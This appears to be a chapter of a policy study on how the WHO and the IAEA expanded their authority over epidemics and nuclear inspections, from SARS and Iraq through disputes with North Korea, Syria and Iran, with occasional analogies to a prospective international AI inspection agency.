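In early 2003 the world's only binding rules on epidemics were the International Health Regulations, which the WHO's members had adopted in 1969 and later narrowed to cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003) acknowledges that governments often reported outbreaks late because they feared losing trade and tourism. Under these rules the secretariat could do little until a government reported something. In the late 1990s it had also started to collect unofficial reports, many from professional networks on the internet, and the Assembly had approved of this in 2001. Members had been discussing a revision of the Regulations since 1995 but had not finished it.

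SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in China in November 2002. The Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak, but the WHO learned of it from unofficial sources. The secretariat issued global alerts on 12 and 15 March 2003, according to the WHO (2003), and on 27 March it recommended that airports in certain affected areas screen departing passengers. On 2 April it advised people to postpone all but essential travel to Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong province. On 23 April it extended the advice to Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto.

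Lawyers and political scientists differ on how far this went beyond the rules. In *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control*, Fidler (2003) calls the legal authority for the alerts unclear because neither the Regulations nor the Constitution expressly provided for them. In *WHO decides on the exception?*, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen count the travel warnings among several acts that exceeded the organization's mandate. They also include its public criticism of China for suppressing information, since the WHO had traditionally not criticized its members publicly.

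The secretariat had a better case than the Assembly did in 1993. The spread of disease is plainly the WHO's business, and the Constitution lists making recommendations on international health among the organization's functions. But it was doubtful whether the director-general could make them alone, because the Constitution gives the Assembly the authority to recommend measures, and the director-general had acted without asking it. A court might well have found an implied power, but no state took the matter to court.

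Canada came closest to challenging the WHO's new power to issue warnings. By 25 April it had reported 341 probable or suspected cases and 18 deaths. That day, Health Canada's *Update #39* (2003) announced that the government had formally disputed the warning about Toronto. Canadian officials told the WHO that it had relied on outdated data and should withdraw the advice immediately. They said that transmission was confined to hospitals, households and a few other known settings, and the health minister made the same case by telephone to Gro Harlem Brundtland, the WHO's director-general. Arguing about the data was the quickest way to help Toronto's hotels, but as Fidler observes, Canada never disputed the WHO's authority to issue a warning.

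Brundtland lifted the warning after one week, effective 30 April. In WHO's *Travel advice for Toronto, situation in China* (2003), she said that there were fewer probable cases, that twenty days had passed since the last transmission in the community, and that no new confirmed cases had travelled abroad. Canada had also promised to carry out the airport screening that the WHO had recommended in March. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen describe other governments that also protested in public while working to meet the WHO's criteria.

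A travel warning works because travellers and airlines read it. The government concerned doesn't have to agree or cooperate, and it cannot prevent publication. Warnings harm a few places at a time and give every other country useful information, so most members had good reason to tolerate the practice. An AI agency could similarly publish a warning about a dangerous model, or satellite evidence of an undeclared data centre, without entering the country concerned.

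### What the members endorsed and what they refused

The members gave their approval on 28 May 2003, during the outbreak. The World Health Assembly's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003) asked the director-general to take unofficial reports into account and to alert other countries to serious threats. But it required the secretariat to inform the government concerned before an alert and to develop the criteria for alerts jointly with the member states.

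The Assembly was more careful about visits. According to Fidler, the secretariat's draft would have let WHO teams conduct "on-the-spot studies" after merely informing the government. The adopted text instead has the director-general "collaborate with national authorities", so a team still needs the country's permission. Fidler says newspapers that reported wide new powers for the WHO were wrong to include inspections without an invitation, and adds that the resolution was not legally binding.

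The secretariat described the resolution to its own advantage. WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003) said the resolution "confirms and underlines" the organization's authority to verify outbreaks from unofficial sources and to investigate on the spot. The word "confirms" implied that the WHO already had this authority. Fidler also cites a Washington Post report that the WHO had wanted to write the new powers into the binding Regulations immediately, but held back for fear that members would refuse. If the report is right, the secretariat chose a resolution because it was easier to pass, and then used it to prepare the way for binding rules.

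### The Regulations of 2005

Two years later, on 23 May 2005, the Assembly adopted those rules as the new International Health Regulations, which entered into force on 15 June 2007 (Jansen 2021). They needed no ratification, because under the WHO Constitution, regulations on the spread of disease bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation within a set time (ASIL, *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*). The founding treaty had therefore allowed the Assembly to expand the WHO's powers by vote from the beginning, while letting any government that objected opt out. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) trace the new framework partly to an "unprecedented self-assertion of executive powers" by the secretariat during SARS.

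The drafters replaced the short list of diseases with a general category, the "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The director-general decides whether one exists and must consult the affected state and an emergency committee of outside experts, but neither can veto the decision. If the state still disagrees after 48 hours, the committee considers the matter and the state may present its views before the director-general makes the final determination. In July 2022 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although more committee members opposed the step than supported it.

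After declaring an emergency, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, which may cover screening, quarantine, travel or trade. The Regulations define them as "non-binding advice". They expire after three months unless the director-general renews them, and they cannot continue past the second annual Assembly after the declaration. The director-general must consider the views of the states directly concerned, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence and whether a less restrictive measure would be enough.

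States' duties, by contrast, are binding. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency, and must respond within 24 hours when the secretariat asks about an unofficial report. If it then turns down an offer of help, the secretariat may share what it knows with other governments when the risk is serious enough. A state that restricts travel more severely than the WHO recommends must give its reasons. There is no penalty for breaking any of these rules, and WHO staff still cannot enter a country that refuses them.

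If a government hides an outbreak and local doctors report it abroad, the WHO's director-general can ask the government for an explanation, tell other countries, declare an emergency over its objection and advise airports to screen passengers. But WHO staff cannot take a sample from a patient without the government's agreement. In 2003 and again in 2005, members gave up control over what the organization may announce but kept control over who crosses their borders. An AI agency might want to enter data centres, and entry is the kind of power states have been least willing to grant.

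### The reaction to the 2009 influenza pandemic

The WHO first used the new procedure in April 2009, for swine flu, and declared a pandemic in June. Many governments bought large amounts of vaccine, and some had contracts with manufacturers that took effect once the WHO made the declaration. The disease turned out to be fairly mild. Journalists, government representatives and European parliamentarians attacked the WHO for relying on a committee whose members it kept secret, and some alleged that vaccine makers had captured the decision. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of commercial influence but criticized the secrecy. The WHO has since published the names of its emergency committees' members.

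Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen read the episode as a warning about emergency powers in general, and they recommend more transparency and outside checks. Their argument depends on non-binding declarations influencing what governments do. A later essay, *The WHO's new emergency powers* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder, 2014), calls such declarations "de facto authoritative points of reference" for governments. The vaccine purchases support this, at least for 2009, but many governments closed their borders against the WHO's advice during the Covid-19 pandemic.

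Members left the power to declare emergencies intact, but the secretariat used it hesitantly afterwards. The director-general did not declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa until August 2014, more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak. By then, nearly a thousand people had died. Internal documents later published by the Associated Press showed that officials worried a declaration would anger the affected countries and harm their economies. *The Plausibility and Resolvability of Legal Claims Against China and WHO*, a chapter in a book on Covid-19, notes that critics blamed the WHO for giving too much weight to China's views in January 2020, when it declared an emergency without recommending travel restrictions. An organization can be reluctant to use a legal power against a member whose cooperation it needs.

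### Amendments and an American rejection

After Covid-19, some members wanted to strengthen the Regulations. In January 2022 the United States proposed that the WHO should no longer have to consult the affected state before acting on unofficial reports. Other governments were unwilling to go that far, and that May the Assembly changed little except the timetable for later amendments. It cut the period for rejecting an amendment from eighteen months to ten. Health Policy Watch reported that the ten months were a concession, since the earlier draft had allowed only nine.

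Members then submitted more than 300 further proposals, which WHO's *Reference document* (2023) sets out article by article. Some would have removed the word "non-binding" from the definition of the WHO's recommendations, and one would have had states undertake to follow them. These changes could have made the director-general's advice binding, but the negotiators dropped them.

The Assembly adopted a much milder package on 1 June 2024. No nation objected, according to *World Health Assembly Wraps Up by Passing New IHR* (2024) in The Washington Stand, the news site of an American Christian lobbying group. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the director-general declares under the existing procedure. They also create a committee of member states to oversee how governments carry out the Regulations, and a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries.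 The WHO's recommendations are still non-binding.

The United States, with Donald Trump back in the presidency, rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. His administration said the new text would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. That is wrong, because the definition of a recommendation had not changed. But the rejection was lawful, and the United States did not have to prove its reading correct. The amendments took effect for most other members that September. Letting states opt out allows an organization to grow without unanimous consent, but it leaves members under different rules.

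### The Pandemic Agreement's disclaimer

The members negotiated a separate treaty at the same time, the Pandemic Agreement, on preventing pandemics and sharing vaccines and other supplies. Opponents in several countries claimed that it would hand national health policy to the WHO, so the negotiators ruled this out in the clause on the secretariat. Under the text circulated with the adopting resolution (WHO, 2025), nothing in the agreement may be interpreted as letting the director-general or the staff direct or change a country's laws or policies, or require particular measures such as travel bans, vaccine mandates or lockdowns. In committee, 124 states voted for the agreement, none voted against and 11 abstained. The Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025.

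The secretariat never had the power to order a lockdown, but without the clause a future director-general might have claimed that the agreement's broad aims implied a power to require certain measures. A state can now point to words that exclude this. The clause governs only the interpretation of the Pandemic Agreement, so the director-general can still declare emergencies and issue advice under the Regulations. It also applies only to the secretariat, and the agreement creates a conference of the parties that will make its own decisions. Drafters of an AI treaty could use a similar clause to rule out an implied power to shut down data centres, but they would have to name every organ that might claim that power.

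The agreement is still not in force. States cannot sign it until they have adopted an annex on how countries will share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and what vaccines, tests and medicines they will receive in return. Sixty states must then ratify it. Members had meant to finish the annex by May 2026, but in September they still disagreed about which pathogens it should cover, what role laboratories and databases should have, and to whom an advisory group would report (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). On 2 November, Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Anne-Claire Amprou of France was joining the leadership of the talks.

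Two weeks of negotiation in Geneva that month brought the sides closer. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, as reporting considerable progress on both access to pathogens and sharing the benefits. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that the new target is the Assembly of May 2027. The disclaimer settled the sovereignty dispute for most governments, but it did nothing to resolve the one between richer and poorer countries over who gets the vaccines.

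### The American withdrawal

The United States first gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020, to take effect a year later, but President Joe Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025 and ended American participation in the talks on the Pandemic Agreement. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The WHO Constitution has no clause on leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for the current year. The United States left with about $260 million unpaid.

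The growth of the WHO's powers does not fully explain the American exit. In 2020 Trump complained that the WHO had trusted China's assurances and advised against travel restrictions, so he was accusing it of doing too little against a member. His 2025 order also cited the size of American contributions and the organization's failure to reform. Fear of the WHO's power over national policy was prominent when the United States rejected the amendments that July, but it had decided to leave six months earlier.

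The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, and its departure reduced the organization's capacity more than any of the legal limits did. At a meeting in May 2025, the remaining members cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and the secretariat began to lay off staff. The members also agreed at that meeting to raise their compulsory contributions by 20 per cent.

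## The nuclear inspectorate after Iraq: from declared sites to undeclared ones

Unlike the WHO's staff, the IAEA's inspectors have a legal right to enter member states and examine sites there. Until 1991 they used it almost entirely at places that governments had declared. Then they learned that Iraq, whose reactors they had been visiting for years, had been working on nuclear weapons in other buildings, some of them on the same site. Over the next six years the agency extended its reach to undeclared places, partly by reinterpreting its existing agreements and partly by asking states to sign a new one. Its lawyers had to work out which measures required the new agreement.

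### What the inspectors could already do

The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute of 1956, gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" connected with the material they must check, but only where a state has accepted inspection in its safeguards agreement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, every member except the five recognized nuclear powers must accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material. A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated a standard text for these agreements, and the board approved it by consensus in April 1971. The agency published the corrected version in 1972 as Information Circular 153 (INFCIRC/153).

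The second paragraph of the standard agreement gives the agency the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. The detailed rules that follow are much narrower. On a routine inspection, inspectors compare a plant's records with the government's reports and measure the material. They may go only to "strategic points", places inside a declared plant that the agency and the government have agreed on beforehand.

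Paragraph 73 adds the *special inspection*. If the agency considers the information it has "not adequate" to fulfil its responsibilities, it may seek access to further information or locations. Paragraph 77 requires the agency and the state to consult at once, after which the agency may obtain access "in agreement with the State". A state that disputes the need for access can take the question to the board and then to three arbitrators. But if the board decides that access is essential and urgent, it can demand access before the dispute is settled. If the agency still cannot verify that no material has been diverted, the board can report the state to the UN Security Council. No agreement fixes a period of notice, as a British minister told the UK Parliament (1992).

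The agency therefore had something close to an express power to visit undeclared places. The text does not qualify the word "locations", and inspectors cannot fulfil a duty that covers all nuclear material by looking only at what a government reports. A government could answer that the detailed rules deal almost entirely with accounting for reported material, and that paragraph 77 still requires its agreement. Even so, the agency had a stronger textual basis for such visits than the imaginary AI agency, whose treaty mentions only "declared data centres".

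For two decades the agency hardly used this power. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history written for the US government from the board's records, blame both the text and the way the agency applied it. Inspectors checked that declarations were correct, meaning that the reported material was where it should be, but paid little attention to whether they were complete. Special inspections came to seem confrontational, something a director-general should attempt only with a compelling case. Rosenthal and colleagues also suspect a tacit assumption that other members' intelligence services would find any hidden programme and tell the agency where to look.

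### What Iraq had hidden

After the Gulf War of 1991, Security Council resolution 687 gave inspectors far wider access in Iraq than Iraq's safeguards agreement had. At the Tuwaitha research centre, Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. In other buildings there, which inspectors had never visited, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium and tested equipment for enriching uranium, the process that can make it usable in a bomb. Iraq had also built or begun larger plants at undeclared sites across the country.

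Iraq broke its agreement by concealing nuclear material, and gaps in the rules made this easier. At Al Qaim it produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate without having to report where or how much, because full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel. Foreign companies sold it centrifuge parts, and no rule required the exporting countries to tell the agency. A government normally had to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Several large Iraqi plants had not reached that point when the war began, so Iraq had no firm obligation to disclose them.

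At least one government had suspected the enrichment site at Tarmiya before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt the agency could have done much with a tip at the time, because it would have needed far stronger evidence to justify a special inspection. Hans Blix, the director-general, told a US Senate committee in 1991 that the inspection system should have "sharper teeth". That November his staff sent the board their first proposals.

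### The board rereads the agreement

The board made two decisions in February 1992, the first of which concerned special inspections. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992), the board "reaffirmed" the agency's right to conduct them and to obtain access to additional information and locations. The secretariat had stated in its paper that this right extended to undeclared places, and few members objected. Since the board was only reaffirming a right, no government had to sign or ratify anything.

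Members did attach a limit, expecting special inspections "only on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues point out that this could mean either that governments thought violations would be rare or that they wanted the agency to hold back even when it suspected one. That autumn, a speaker at the IAEA's General Conference described a confirmed authority to inspect wherever there were signs of undeclared material, but did not mention the limit.

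The members also disagreed about whether the text they had approved let the secretariat use foreign intelligence. The secretariat wanted to use information that governments had gathered by their own means, which would include spy satellites, but the board's decision did not mention such information. Germany and Belgium regretted the omission, and the German delegate insisted that the director-general could use information from any source. France thought the agreed wording allowed this, but other members spoke only of "additional" information.

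The board's other decision closed the 180-day gap. Governments were now to tell the agency as soon as they decided to build a nuclear plant and to send a full description at least 180 days before construction began. The deadline appears in the Subsidiary Arrangements, technical documents that the agency and each state can change without amending the safeguards agreement. The board could therefore adopt the policy in one meeting, but it still had to ask every government to accept the new wording. Iran later claimed the right to return to the old timetable.

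The secretariat had less success with proposals that had little basis in the standard agreement. In January 1992 it proposed that states report their exports, imports and production of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and that inspectors verify the reports. Japan objected that the part on equipment went beyond INFCIRC/153 and would require large changes in national law. Others worried about the cost. In early 1993 the board approved a voluntary scheme that no longer covered production or imports of equipment and gave inspectors no new verification rights. Developing countries also secured a rule that only the board could approve changes to the list of equipment, which came from a group of supplier states they did not belong to.

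### North Korea refuses

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992. Its government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements, and had obtained less than 100 grams. The inspectors analysed samples of the plutonium and residue wiped from the equipment that had handled it. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it might have had much more than it admitted.

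American satellite images then revealed two undeclared structures near the separation plant. They looked like radioactive waste stores that someone had tried to disguise. Waste from the plant would help show how much plutonium it had produced, so the agency asked to visit. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to the plant.

In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused again. Rosenthal and colleagues write that board members were "stunned to silence" when the secretariat showed them the American images. A year earlier the board had been unable to agree on a sentence about foreign intelligence, but it accepted the images as evidence, which settled whether it could use such intelligence. On 25 February it demanded access under the urgent procedure for the first time.

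North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, with China and Libya voting against. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and China and Pakistan abstained. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. Under a deal the two countries made in 1994, it froze its plutonium plants under the agency's supervision, but the special inspection never took place.

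Legally, the agency got nearly everything it asked for. The board endorsed its reading of the agreement and used the emergency procedure as written, but neither the board nor the Council could make North Korea admit the inspectors. An AI agency with the same powers could expose an undeclared data centre and put its owner's government under pressure, but it would still depend on the great powers for anything more. The inspectors in North Korea were also helped because the suspect buildings stood close to plants they were already visiting. An AI agency's inspectors might have no such starting point for a data centre in another part of the country.

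In the same years South Africa, under a safeguards agreement of the same type, let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. They asked about a shaft in the Kalahari Desert that had been built for a nuclear test and hidden under a concrete pad used for servicing vehicles. Pressure over such sites contributed to South Africa's decision to disclose in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The agency then brought in weapons specialists and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. It did not need to demand a special inspection, because the government wanted to prove it had changed course and so had strong reason to cooperate.

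Before 1993 the agency had carried out one special inspection, in Romania, where a new government invited it to clear up what the previous one had done. It did not formally demand another in the three decades after North Korea's refusal, so special inspections were even rarer than the board's phrase "rare occasions" suggested. Olli Heinonen, who had just left his post as head of the agency's inspectorate, urged it to use the power in Syria in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010), arguing that its reluctance put its own authority in question. But a failed demand also damages an inspectorate, because everyone sees that a state can refuse and keep its secrets.

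### Which measures needed new consent

Special inspections were too drastic for everyday use, so the agency wanted ordinary ways of finding hidden activities. In 1993 an advisory group of experts recommended several, some borrowed from the new treaty on chemical weapons. Germany worried that such measures would make the agency look like an "international police force", and India feared "police on the prowl". That November the secretariat set up Programme 93+2, so called because it began in 1993 and had about two years to produce proposals. Its staff had to examine the cost, technical value and legal basis of each measure.

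They divided the measures into Part 1, which the agency could carry out under existing agreements, and Part 2, which required further authority from each state. The table gives examples from the legal evaluation that Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce.

| Subject | Under existing agreements | With new consent |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental samples | At places already open to inspectors | At other places in the country |
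| Research | Work that uses nuclear material | Work on the fuel cycle without nuclear material |
| Unannounced visits | Strategic points in declared plants | Other places on the same site |
| Information from the state | Designs of new plants at an early stage | Uranium mines and makers of nuclear equipment |

Environmental sampling is the clearest example of how the lawyers decided what the standard agreement already allowed. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for microscopic particles that reveal what people have been doing nearby. The agreement does not mention this technique, but paragraph 74 allows inspectors to use "other objective methods" that have proved technically feasible. The secretariat therefore concluded that inspectors could take samples anywhere they already had a right to be, but not in a field or factory that was closed to them. Sampling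 greatly increased what inspectors could discover without giving them access to any new places. An AI agency might make the same argument for a new way of analysing the records or chips at a declared data centre.

In March 1995 members argued over how much authority the agency could claim by interpreting its existing agreements. Sudan, speaking for the developing countries, said that several measures went beyond those agreements, and Egypt wanted the agreements read narrowly. France, on behalf of the European Union, said that anything new would need an explicit and voluntary commitment from each state. The board also considered a declaration, issued by itself or the General Conference, that would interpret the agreements to cover the new measures without any state having to ratify anything.

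The secretariat advised caution. It thought the board could read the Statute and INFCIRC/153 liberally, but that the staff should not read more authority into agreements than was "clearly implied". It pointed out that each safeguards agreement is a contract between the agency and one state, so the agency cannot decide alone what the agreement means. It also did not want to rely on governments that volunteered extra access, because they could withdraw permission at any time.

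This was a narrower view of implied powers than the International Court of Justice took in its 1949 and 1962 opinions on the UN, and the structure of the nuclear system helps explain why. The UN's organs interpret a charter that all members share, and each judges its own jurisdiction first, but the nuclear inspectors work under separate agreements, and the other party to each can object. If an AI agency's inspection rights came from individual agreements with states, its board would probably have less room to expand them than if they came from the founding treaty.

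The board settled the purpose of the system by interpretation, declaring in March 1995 that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations, so as to give credible assurance that there were no undeclared activities. The IAEA's General Conference repeated the phrase about correctness and completeness in a 2024 resolution. In June 1995 the board took note of the director-general's plan to carry out the Part 1 measures, which needed no further approval. Finding hidden material was now an accepted part of the inspectors' task, but they still needed states' signatures for most of the new access.

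### The Additional Protocol

The secretariat scaled back its proposals during drafting. By May 1995 it had dropped a request for information about commercial, industrial and military activities near nuclear sites. Brazil complained that one of its nuclear plants bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might have to admit inspectors. The secretariat replied that it did not expect to ask for such visits, much as it had promised that special inspections would be rare. The final text required states to routinely report exports, but not imports, of listed equipment, and the lists excluded goods that also had ordinary industrial uses.

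A committee open to all members negotiated the draft from July 1996 to April 1997, and the board approved it that May as the Model Additional Protocol. Rosenthal and colleagues credit strong American leadership and cite an account that President Bill Clinton had to telephone Chancellor Helmut Kohl to change Germany's position. They also think the protocol would have failed if the five recognized nuclear powers had not agreed to accept parts of it. Countries with large civilian industries did not want burdens that their competitors escaped. The United States accepted all the measures, while Russia and China accepted only those concerning their dealings with states without nuclear weapons.

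The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the protocol as a legal document that the agency negotiates with an individual state to add inspection authority to that state's safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research and the manufacture of key equipment even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to any place on a nuclear site, often with two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection, and to other declared locations with 24 hours' notice. At Tuwaitha, this access would have let them into the buildings next to the reactors.

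Inspectors can also ask to take environmental samples at a location they choose elsewhere in the country. If the government cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means, such as a visit to a neighbouring place. It may also restrict what they see to protect commercial or military secrets, provided the inspectors can still answer their question.

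The protocol was meant to make such visits more routine than special inspections, but not automatic. Article 4, as quoted in *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, training material from the American national laboratory PNNL, bars the agency from "mechanistically or systematically" verifying everything a state reports. The agency can choose places to visit on nuclear sites and at mines to check that nothing is undeclared. At most other locations, it needs a question or an inconsistency to resolve. Satellite images of an unexplained building would give an inspector such a question, which the inspector could raise without accusing the government of anything or calling a board vote.

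The drawback of this method is that a state can stay out. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 144 states had a protocol in force on 30 June 2025, 28 years after the board approved the model. Of these, 138 also had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the type based on INFCIRC/153. Another 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no protocol in force. Brazil, which enriches uranium, opposes making the protocol the standard for the agency's inspections, according to Hiroshima for Peace. A draft final document for an NPT review conference called joining the protocol a "sovereign decision" that becomes a legal obligation only once the protocol is in force.

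Governments still bargain over the distinction between declared and undeclared sites, which Iraq exploited. A proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow inspections with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

### The dispute over the state-level concept

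The protocol extended the inspectors' access with states' consent. Meanwhile, without asking states to sign anything, the secretariat was changing how it used the access it already had. It had previously inspected each type of plant according to fixed criteria, so similar reactors received similar attention whatever country they were in. During the 2000s it began to look at each country as a whole and plan inspections around what that country might be able to do, an approach it called the state-level concept.

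Staff first list the technical routes by which a state could obtain enough material for a bomb, such as diverting plutonium from a declared plant or building a secret one. They estimate how long each route would take and give priority to quick routes and those involving the most sensitive material. Then they choose inspections and other checks likely to detect each step. A country with an enrichment plant may therefore get more attention than one with a single research reactor, and two countries with identical reactors may get different treatment.

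Russia led the objections in 2012. It had little to fear for its own plants because, as a nuclear-weapon state, it chose which ones to open to inspectors. Its diplomats complained that the secretariat had developed the concept without the approval of the member states. They feared that judgements about a country as a whole would be subjective, and that Western governments could influence them by supplying intelligence. Russia had criticized the agency's report on Iran the previous November, which relied partly on such intelligence. Some developing countries also worried that the secretariat would treat states unequally and give itself more discretion than their agreements allowed.

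The secretariat's defenders could point to the standard agreement, which requires the agency to concentrate on the material that states could most readily turn into weapons and to minimize its checks on the rest. Efficient inspection requires some judgement about where to look. But the critics had a reasonable objection about procedure, because a secretariat can alter the effect of an agreement without amending its text by changing which facts count and how much suspicion each one justifies.

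The General Conference asked for an explanation in September 2012, and the secretariat reported to the board in August 2013. Russia and others found the report too vague. After a year of consultations, the secretariat produced a much longer supplement in August 2014. In it, the secretariat gave assurances that the concept would create no new rights or obligations and would not change the interpretation of existing ones. The agency would apply the concept strictly within each state's own agreement and would not use it to obtain Additional Protocol access from states that had not joined the protocol. The agency would also consider only a short list of objective factors about each country. The board took note of the supplement that September, and the General Conference welcomed the clarifications.

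The secretariat kept its method, and the doubtful governments obtained a written denial that it contained any new power. They can quote that denial if an inspector ever argues that the method implies a right of entry. When the IAEA revised its procedure for planning inspections in 2024, it again told members that this had "no impact on the existing rights and obligations" of either side. It had by then consulted 25 members of the board, and experts from countries including Russia and Brazil had helped to develop the method. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the new procedure to 45 states, all of which had accepted the Additional Protocol. It expected to make no more inspection visits than before in almost all of them.

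## Nuclear inspections in Syria and Iran: authority that members would not or could not enforce

By 2007 the IAEA's board had confirmed that inspectors could ask to enter undeclared places, and dozens of states had accepted the Additional Protocol. Syria and Iran still kept inspectors away from suspected sites. In some of these disputes the agency had no legal right to what it wanted. In others it had a right but did not use it, or used it and the state could refuse with few consequences.

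### The bombed building in Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Within seven weeks Syria had demolished and buried the remains. The United States did not brief the agency until April 2008, when it said the building had been an almost finished nuclear reactor. Syria called it a military site connected with missiles.

Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. It let inspectors visit the site once, on 23 June 2008, and the IAEA (2008) described the visit as "a transparency measure", implying that Syria had no duty to allow it. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from the Israeli missiles, but the agency thought this improbable because of the particles' shape and distribution. Syria refused the agency's requests to return to the site, to see where the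 debris had gone, and to visit three other locations that might be connected with the reactor.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) sets out the legal dispute. Syria argued that the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work, so it owed the agency no further information. The agency replied that comprehensive agreements contain no exception for military sites, and it offered to protect any secrets. The agency could have tested this view by demanding a special inspection. According to Hibbs's *The IAEA and Syria* (2011), Washington urged the director-general, Yukiya Amano, to request one, but he did not.

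Amano asked his staff to reach a conclusion from the evidence they had. They compared the building's dimensions with those of a North Korean reactor, studied satellite images and calculated that the pumps at the river could have cooled a reactor of that size. In May 2011 he reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Hibbs writes that the agency's experts were virtually certain and that its lawyers added the qualification.

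On 9 June 2011 the board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in breach of its agreement and report it to the Security Council. According to Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, governments that abstained disliked the agency's reliance on foreign intelligence and thought that a finding of "very likely" was too weak a basis for a referral. Russia, which voted against, argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace.

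Two former heads of the agency's inspectorate thought Amano had weakened his own case. Olli Heinonen, who had urged a special inspection in 2010, told Crail the case would have been clearer if the agency had used all its authority, and Bruno Pellaud said a Syrian refusal would have given the referral much more substance. They were probably right about the board. Delegates could argue about what a demolished building had been, but they could hardly have disputed a formal refusal. A special inspection would not have answered Russia's objection, though, and Russia had a veto in the Security Council, which took no action. Hibbs also links Russia's vote to its good relations with the Syrian government and its anger over NATO's intervention in Libya.

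The inspectors got their answers after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in 2024. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the new government promised unrestricted access and, in July 2026, told the agency it had discovered undeclared nuclear material. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026), the agency was then able to confirm that the old government had been building a reactor and had also hidden a fuel plant and a storage site for the fuel. Inspectors found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, most of it in fuel rods. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the board agreed without objection on 9 September 2026 that Syria was no longer in breach.

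Britain's delegate said that day that the system can resolve even the oldest disputes when states engage constructively (Farrey 2026, *Syria*). But Syria began to engage fully only because its government fell. Until then, tons of undeclared uranium remained outside international supervision through more than a decade of civil war.

### Iran and the rule on early notice

The board also voted on Iran that day, in a dispute that had begun in 2003. That year, inspectors established that Iran had concealed nuclear work, including enrichment experiments, for about eighteen years. Under pressure, Iran accepted modified Code 3.1, the board's 1992 rule on early notice of new nuclear plants.

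In March 2007, days after the Security Council had tightened sanctions, Iran announced that it was suspending the rule and returning to the old 180-day deadline. Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the change. The agency answered that Article 39 of the safeguards agreement lets the two sides change these technical arrangements only by mutual consent, and that the agreement has no provision for one side to suspend them. The secretariat had accepted in the 1990s that it could not reinterpret such agreements alone, and the same reasoning applied to Iran.

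The agency had the better argument, but the consequences of Iran's return to the old timetable were less clear. In 2009 the agency's legal adviser told the board that Iran was acting inconsistently with the technical arrangements, but that it was difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself because the agency had accepted the old timetable for about two decades. That September Iran disclosed an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, shortly before Western leaders revealed it publicly. The declaration was years late under the 1992 rule, but Iran maintained that it was early under the old one.

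The Security Council backed the agency in 2010, when resolution 1929 required Iran to apply modified Code 3.1, but Iran still does not apply it. As of September 2026, Iran had not told the agency the exact location of its newest declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), a statement for Britain, France, Germany and the United States.

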